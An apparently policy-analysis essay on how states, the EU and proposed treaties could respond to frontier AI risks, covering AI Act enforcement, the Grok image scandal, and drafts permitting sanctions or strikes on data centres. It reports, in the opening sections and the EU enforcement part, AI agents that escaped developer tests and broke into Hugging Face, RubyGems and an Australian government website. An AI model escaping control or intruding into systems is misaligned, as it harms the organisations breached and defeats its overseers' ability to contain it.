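On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. The Indian Express reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. This is a simpler case between states than the break-in at Hugging Face, which, like OpenAI, is an American company. International law normally lets only the state where a company is incorporated bring a claim on its behalf, so France normally could not bring one for Hugging Face, even though its founders are French.

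Because OpenAI is a private company, Australia could not hold the United States responsible for the agent's actions unless the US government had directed or controlled OpenAI's conduct. Otherwise, Australia would have to argue that the United States had failed in its own duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, which would be difficult for several reasons.

American knowledge of the risk may be the hardest thing to prove. The June intrusion came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. The RubyGems incident was earlier, but Australia would need to show what American officials knew about it, or should have known. If another agent escaped in 2027, the American government could hardly claim surprise, since its representative attended a Security Council meeting on the subject. Kratsios's account of testing with the labs could then help either side, because it is evidence both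 that the United States was making an effort and that it knew there was a risk.

The harm may also have been too small. Reading some private files is much less serious than shutting down a hospital, and lawyers disagree about whether an intrusion into government computers is unlawful in itself. France thinks it can violate sovereignty, while Britain doubts that there is a separate rule against it. Australia would have a better case if the agent had damaged the site or exposed people's personal data. It would find it harder to show that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion if the agent's operator was a customer in a third country.

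If Australia overcame all this, it could ask the United States to prevent a repetition and to pay for the investigation and repairs. It could not force the United States before the International Court of Justice, because the United States has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction since 1986. Australia could in theory take countermeasures, but it would be very reluctant to do so because it relies on the United States for its defence.

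Acting against OpenAI itself looks easier. Australia could suspend government contracts with the company, demand its records as a condition of doing business, or sue it for the cost of the intrusion. Criminal charges would be harder to bring, because hacking laws usually require intent. Bengio told the Council that the agents' actions this summer would have been crimes if a human had committed them. But a company that loses control of a test may not have intended a break-in.

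The incidents also complicate the case for broad restrictions. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. If the UN had listed every Chinese developer, Hugging Face might have lost a tool it needed during the attack.

### Red lines and the calls for independent oversight

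In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things AI should never do or be used for. The campaign's examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. By early December 2026, governments had not reached a general agreement on red lines. The ban Amodei requested on using AI to develop biological weapons would be an obvious first step. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons themselves, and in 2025 Trump offered to lead an effort to enforce it using AI.

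UN Secretary-General António Guterres returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, at a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common minimum standards for frontier systems and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He also wanted companies to be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. The Secretary-General can bring any threat to peace to the Council's attention but cannot make states accept oversight. Guterres's term ends on 31 December.

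Some of the companies have signed an international declaration that their host government did not. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, who signed it on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and six other companies also signed, but the United States and China did not. The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The governments agreed that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

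The declaration creates no body to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic keeps these promises. It also commits them to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. For an American developer, this could mean that Washington has the final say. Other governments could still make keeping the promises a condition of selling in their markets, which would give the promises legal force there without American consent.

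## The European Union and foreign AI developers

The EU can order an American company to withdraw an AI model from the European market without the US government's consent. Such an order restricts market access, like the EU's ban on unsafe foreign airlines. It can stop sales in the EU, but it can't stop the company from training the model in the United States or selling it in other countries.

The EU doesn't need American consent because it is regulating business on its own territory, and a company that dislikes the conditions can stay out of the EU market.

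Few governments have used this power on AI developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It found that, among these, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and that 22% of the provisions it mapped were in binding law.

### Which developers the AI Act covers

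The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley notes. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models to this group. The provider must evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce risks such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, so the EU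 may learn of the model before its release.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

### From a questionnaire to a withdrawal order

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which has four main powers over general-purpose models:

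1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the provider must give access on request, including to source code.
3. Under European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".
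4. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in sales would risk €1.2 billion.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93 of the AI Act. It calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks fail. Before fining a company, it must disclose its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts. These protections are much better than those Yassin Kadi had when the UN put him on its sanctions list in 2001.

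A recall would do little about copies of a model that Europeans had already downloaded.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes delays for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

| Date | What starts to apply |
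|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
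| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it required more than 30 companies to explain why they had not published proper training summaries. It also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

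OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about the agents that had escaped from their tests that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within the month. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

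A case could fail because the agents escaped during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. But The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

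The Commission's reading is plausible but untested. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial, so an accidental escape does not qualify. The Commission would have an easier case if the agents ran on models that the companies already sold in Europe, because the duty to manage systemic risk clearly applies to those. For an unreleased model, it would have to persuade a court that European law can apply to a private experiment in California because of its effects inside the EU.

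The AI Office may also be too small for a long dispute with several developers. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Benifei wants the office to have more technical staff and political backing.

### The Grok images

The EU's best-known action against a foreign AI company began under a different law. In late December 2025, users of X started asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. According to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 depicting children.

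On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Regnier dismissed this, saying that child abuse material was not a premium privilege. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, and neither country needed a treaty or American permission.

On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers. It also promised to block the creation of such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. In tests that Reuters published in early February, Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even after reporters told it that the subjects had not consented.

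Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service. But Ofcom said it could not investigate image generation in the separate Grok app because of how the law treats chatbots.

The Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* (The Brussels Times) says the case covers whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".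 The case was still open in early December 2026.

The Commission opened this investigation twelve days after the main change X made in January, so X's January changes cannot be credited to it. The Asian blocks, the British investigation and an earlier order to preserve documents about Grok may have added to the pressure on X. California's attorney general also opened an investigation on 14 January. Grok is therefore only a partial example of outsiders overruling a host, because an important part of the host country wanted the same thing as the outsiders.

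The AI Act did not ban such images at the time. The European Parliament had called for action against "nudification" apps in November 2025, and in March 2026, after the Grok scandal, it added a ban to its version of the Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, companies have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for offering such systems in the EU. The AI Office enforces the ban for AI built into very large platforms, including Grok on X, while national authorities handle most other systems.

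The day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. Members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper system for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission used the DSA to question Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services. Companies that run app stores and search engines are easier to find than the operators of anonymous websites and have far more to lose in Europe.

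### American retaliation

The American government has objected mostly to Europe's platform and competition laws, not to the AI Act. In August 2025 the State Department told its diplomats in Europe to lobby against the Digital Services Act, and President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. He threatened a trade investigation in September, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

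The threats grew more specific after the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data. The case did not concern Grok's images. Later that month, the American trade representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published its count of Grok's images a few weeks later. Ahmed already lived in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

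The American government has also gone to court in Europe, where the Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's attempt to have the EU's General Court annul the fine. The department complained that the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). This argument looks weak in the case of X, which has its EU base in Ireland and millions of European users. It would be much stronger if the Commission tried to require a licence for a training run in Texas.

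X has meanwhile kept working with the Commission. In July 2026, two months before the Justice Department stepped in, the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

### Did American pressure weaken the rules?

Some of the timing suggests that US pressure influenced the Commission. It proposed the Omnibus, with its delays for high-risk systems, on 19 November 2025, after months of tariff threats. Earlier that year it had dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, at about the time Vice-President JD Vance was criticising European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. The Commission also delayed the Google fine for several days in September 2025, reportedly because its trade commissioner was worried about the tariff talks, before imposing it in full.

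But Europe had strong reasons of its own for delay. White & Case says the extra time was meant to help businesses apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which were still unfinished. European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, and several European governments also wanted more time.

The Omnibus is also hard to explain as a concession to the United States. It did not change the rules for general-purpose models, although those are the rules that matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems built by those companies or integrated into very large platforms. American pressure probably made it easier for the Commission to propose a delay that many Europeans already wanted, but the delay might well have happened without that pressure.

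It is harder to tell whether the pressure has made the Commission more timid in its enforcement. The €120 million fine on X was far below the DSA's ceiling of 6% of worldwide turnover, and the Grok investigation has lasted more than ten months. But the Commission took two years over the earlier case against X, so the pace is not unusual. A better test will be whether it opens the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, and what it does if it finds a breach.

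### How a developer can avoid the EU's rules

A developer can withdraw from a market instead of meeting a regulator's demands. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company cut off ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy options and an age check. OpenAI evidently preferred making those changes to losing the Italian market, but they took little effort. A developer asked to delay its best model for a year might withdraw instead, and European businesses that relied on its services would press the Commission to compromise.

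A company can also offer Europeans less than it offers others. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its image-handling models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. Withholding a model protects Europeans from any harm it might do to its users, but not from an attack that someone in another country carries out with it.

Researchers disagree about how much EU rules change what developers do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that a provider can train one model for the whole world and give only its European customers the full paperwork, which costs little. European privacy law had more influence abroad because companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply and saw little reason to run a second, weaker set. Schwab and colleagues also cite Iradukunda's opposing argument, made a year earlier, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the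 model itself. Separate models for each market would be expensive, so a developer that signs the code may follow it everywhere. That seems right for safety training and protection against theft, but it is less convincing for filters on a finished service, which a company can switch on by country, as X promised to do with Grok.

The largest gap concerns models that developers never sell. A company could offer Europeans a modest model and keep its strongest one to write code and do research in the United States. The Act's rules apply mainly to models placed on the market. Its preamble suggests that purely internal use will often fall outside them, even though an internal model can still escape or be stolen.

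The host government can also restrict the EU's access to a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the American government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). If a model isn't sold in Europe, the Commission has little leverage to obtain access by threatening to block sales.

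The EU could respond by making market access depend on a company's conduct worldwide. For example, it could bar a developer from selling any model in Europe unless outside inspectors could examine its unreleased ones. This would still not require American consent, but it would need a new law, and the American government would object much more strongly than it did to a fine over blue checkmarks. American export controls might also forbid the company from giving inspectors access. The EU would then have to decide whether to go without a leading developer's products because inspectors could not examine its unreleased models.

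## Proposed AI agreements that would act against non-members

The EU can set conditions only for its own market, but several groups of researchers have designed agreements under which many states would act together against a government that refuses to join. One design would shut the refusing state's AI out of members' markets. Another, to be led by the United States and China, would also deny that state advanced chips and, as a last resort, let members attack its data centres. A third, for weaker states, would use trade sanctions against the United States and China. No group of governments has adopted any of these designs.

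### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would judge how well a country regulates AI, much as aviation auditors judge a country's oversight of its airlines. It would work as follows:

1. Members agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation certifies each state whose laws and regulator meet the standards. National regulators deal with the companies, so a host needn't let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.
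3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those states.
4. After some lead time, a state that has not written these bans into its own law cannot be certified.

The last step deals with a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would rather leave the cost of enforcement to others. If Germany kept buying AI from an uncertified country, it would risk its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by coordinating with each other. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) left open how an AI organisation could get states to take part, and this is one of the better answers so far. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think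 a few major states could start the scheme and let the trade bans draw in the rest.

The import ban may be too broad to enforce. A Japanese car could contain software that engineers wrote with an American model, and nothing in the car would reveal it. The Montreal Protocol's parties dropped a similar plan for goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Members could limit the ban to AI services and products that run an uncertified model, but a refusing state would then lose less trade.

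The scheme also covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. They expected serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought military arms control would take much longer. That was a reasonable way to start, but a host government could remove a laboratory from the scheme by putting it under the defence ministry.

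Trade law probably allows states to bar imports from countries they have not certified. From the 1990s, the United States barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, because the United States had negotiated with some countries and not others and had insisted on its own methods. The Appellate Body upheld a more flexible version in 2001, after Malaysia challenged it. Members of an AI agreement that banned imports would likewise have to accept foreign rules that worked equally well and offer serious talks to the countries they shut out.

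### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 its staff published a full draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

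The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

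To check this, members would move every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities within 120 days. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden group of chips would be of little use for cheating.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and each country could veto decisions by its technical body. Other members would have far less control. For example, a French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Council could amend the agreement for every member, while France could only recommend changes. France would have given general consent by joining,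 but later decisions would not require its specific consent.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state outside the agreement, and would need permission to sell it other advanced chips. That state could still rent chips in member states under monitoring, unless members decided to stop that too. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services, and says that researchers who move abroad to continue prohibited work should risk arrest. The benefits of joining include access to members' computing power for approved uses and technical help for poorer countries.

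Scher and colleagues propose acting against non-members because they think a partial halt would fail quickly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

MIRI also concedes that neither government is worried enough to sign, so its *Summary* (2026) starts with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and advance notice of major training runs. Others have proposed less drastic deals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

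### Inspections that Washington or Beijing could block

A member that suspects a hidden data centre could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from a member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The member requesting the inspection and the host would both have to approve the inspectors, and no member would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

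The Council acts by consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection in Nevada and China could veto one in Inner Mongolia, but Canada could not veto an inspection on its own territory. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention the accused state has no vote.

The veto would matter less if the two governments could check each other in other ways. The draft gives both of them all the technical body's data, stations inspectors at declared facilities and forbids members to interfere with spy satellites. A refusal would also be a warning. But inspectors at declared facilities can't see what happens at undeclared ones, which challenge inspections are meant to cover.

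Barring the accused from voting would not be enough, because the accuser would then decide alone on a two-member Council. The Council would need several more members, and the United States and China would each worry about whose allies the new members were.

The same consensus rule would apply when the Council decided whether a member had broken the treaty. The Council could formally find Brazil in violation over Brazil's objection, but it could not do so to the United States or China over theirs.

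### Article XII: sanctions, sabotage and strikes

Article XII of the draft lets any member act on credible evidence that a state or company is building superintelligence, or is about to. It makes no difference whether the target has joined. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as:

- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- asset freezes
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council

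If these fail, the member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the threat has gone. The member must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

No one has to approve an attack in advance. The Council reviews it afterwards, again by consensus, so it could not rule an American strike excessive unless the American representative agreed. It could rule against a Japanese strike without Japan's agreement.

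Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave its powers against non-members unstated, as similar treaties often do. They prefer to write them down because a clear threat deters better and written limits make abuse harder. Those are sensible reasons, but a written power also gives governments a legal-sounding excuse to damage a rival's industry. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, after which inspections there almost entirely stopped.

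### The middle-powers proposal

A different proposal assumes that neither the United States nor China will take the lead. It would have middle powers, countries with some economic weight but no realistic chance of building superintelligence first, combine against both. Their usual alternative is to side with one superpower and hope that it controls the technology safely and respects their independence afterwards.

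The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would pass both marks by a small margin. Pressure on a state outside would then rise in stages:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a non-member crosses agreed red lines in AI research, members tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
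3. More dangerous research brings broad trade embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation.
4. In an extreme case, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Members would publish the red lines in advance so that the United States or China would know what to expect, and would impose each penalty jointly so that neither could easily retaliate against a single country. As more states joined, countries would lose more by staying out, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, and the proposal's supporters hope that this would turn a race into cooperation.

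The United States could persuade or pressure members to defect one at a time. It could offer South Korea lower tariffs, remind Poland that it relies on American help for its defense, and threaten a third country's banks. Supporters of the proposal accept that this is a good objection. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, and argue that a government would be hard to bribe if it truly believed superintelligence would end its independence. But such penalties would also make governments slower to join. The American response to European fines on technology companies suggests that the pressure would start early.

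Another weakness is that the plan would work best when governments feel the least urgency about adopting it. If American or Chinese leaders believed they were two to five years from superintelligence, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at lasting dominance. The plan's supporters agree, and say this is why it includes measures beyond sanctions.

Members would also have to write the red lines into very different legal systems. Schwab and colleagues found that AI laws in France, Germany, Singapore, Chile and Peru rely only on absolute prohibitions, while some other middle powers allow activities under certain conditions. Only a few of the jurisdictions they studied prohibit AI systems based on what they can do, so a red line on research into more capable AI would be new law almost everywhere.

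### Can a treaty authorise an attack on a non-member?

Trade bans raise few legal difficulties, but Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Carayannis and Draper note that the Charter still allows self-defence and military measures backed by the Security Council.

A group of states can't add its own exception, because its treaty would not bind outsiders and the Charter would override it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it. Lawyers generally consider the ban on aggression to be such a norm. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader objected that no known treaty permits force against a non-signatory that has not attacked first.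 That seems right as a description of existing treaties.

Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for legal military action. But states accepted the Security Council's power when they joined the UN, and states outside a smaller agreement have not granted its members any such power.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter suggests a better route for a coalition led by the United States and China. If both wanted to stop a training run in a third country, they would need seven more votes on the Security Council and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The Council's decision would then bind the host whether or not it had joined any AI treaty. The MIRI draft mentions the Council only as one of the options to try before using force. A middle-powers coalition could not use this route against either superpower, since each has a veto.

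The law is less clear when the target is a member, because it agreed to Article XII when it joined. A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide or war crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether such advance permission is still valid if the government objects when the troops arrive, so prudent members would assume that it might not be.

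### Does self-defence cover a future AI danger?

The MIRI draft claims that, in addition to any right under the treaty, members already have a right to act under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It argues that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state and would come too fast for states to wait until they were attacked.

*Building the system counts as an armed attack.* An armed attack ordinarily means that a state, or a group it sends, uses serious force against another state. A company training a model has not used force, and its government may have no hostile aim. MIRI mainly fears that a developer will lose control by accident. Supporters would reply that the consequences matter more than the intention. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and compare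 its creation to a large nuclear war. But a badly run nuclear reactor can also kill people across a border, and governments do not treat building one as an armed attack. The premise is more plausible if a host is openly developing the system to disarm its rivals.

The United States, Britain and many other states accept that a country may strike first to prevent an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from the American reaction to the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces destroyed a ship in American waters. It requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming", with no time for deliberation. Some governments and lawyers now also ask whether this is the last chance to prevent the attack. The last-chance test provides the best argument for Article XII, since it might be impossible to stop a superintelligent system once it was running.

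Nobody knows which training run would be the last chance to act because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their draft agreement therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Members could accept that presumption, but non-members have not agreed to it. If it were applied to them, repeating DeepSeek-R1's training would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

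Force must be necessary and proportionate, so the attacker would have to show that sanctions, talks or an appeal to the Security Council could not work in time. Scher and colleagues expect that members could usually shut down a data centre with little harm to people nearby, but hospitals or banks may depend on its computers. Bombing the data centre would also achieve little if the developer had already copied the model elsewhere.

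Past cases mostly count against a broad right of self-defence. In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, claiming self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. In 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice said that Article 51 of the Charter does not let states use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its strict limits. The court gave no opinion on whether states may use force against an attack that is about to happen. The strikes on Iran since 2025 show that powerful states may act anyway, but they do not by themselves change the law.

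The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons offers some support for Article XII. The judges could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, and they were evidently reluctant to tell a government that it must accept its own destruction. However, they were considering what a state may do in extreme self-defence, not how early self-defence can begin.

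Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law should govern dangerous military technology while it is still in development, and that it currently leaves many development decisions to armed forces and their contractors. Supporters of an AI treaty can cite this as a reason for new law, but it also implies that existing law does not yet provide the legal basis Article XII requires. Attacking a non-member's data centre over the size of a training run would almost certainly be illegal today without Security Council authorisation. The attacker would have a much stronger case if it had strong evidence that a system was about to disable another country's defences.

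### Sabotage without a treaty

States might attack each other's AI projects without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival that seemed close to superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage would keep everyone from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and estimates each one:

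| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | It would fear escalation, and might expect to catch up |
| The United States would back down instead of risking a world war | 60% | Hawks might prevail, or developers might move to protected sites |

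Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage would substantially slow AI development. They also imply about a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much of the risk comes from deterrence itself.

Sabotage also lacks a clear trigger, because a company can add computing power month by month, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter, and that China could begin with cyberattacks, leaving time for talks. The advice for making MAIM work includes some uncomfortable steps for governments, such as building data centres far from towns so that rivals could destroy them with fewer deaths, and not making them too secure.

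*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes a more formal system, in which an international body and every participating country could each monitor and halt dangerous AI anywhere in the world, after announcing what would make them act. That would give France or Britain a power that only the strongest states are likely to have now. It would also increase the number of governments that could shut down a project by mistake or for commercial reasons.

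### Who controls the chips

Most of these designs depend on denying chips to a state that refuses. Few industries have so few suppliers:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines for etching the chips | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
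| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could therefore seriously damage American developers if they joined a middle-powers coalition. But ASML's machines contain American technology, and South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support. The United States could also retaliate by withholding Nvidia chips, which European and Asian companies need. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

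The United States has used this leverage against China since 2022, with help from Japan and the Netherlands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's description of the American controls as the start of an unofficial non-proliferation system for AI chips. The controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and Huawei now designs AI chips that Chinese factories make. MIRI considers China's progress slow because each stage of the supply chain is hard to copy, but its draft acknowledges that some notable Chinese chips already exist.

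Chinese chip production is a much bigger threat to an American-led or middle-powers coalition than to the MIRI design, which the United States and China would lead together. Under the MIRI design, Chinese chip factories would be monitored, and a country outside the coalition would have almost nowhere to buy chips. If China stayed out, it could supply itself and sell to other states that refused to join.

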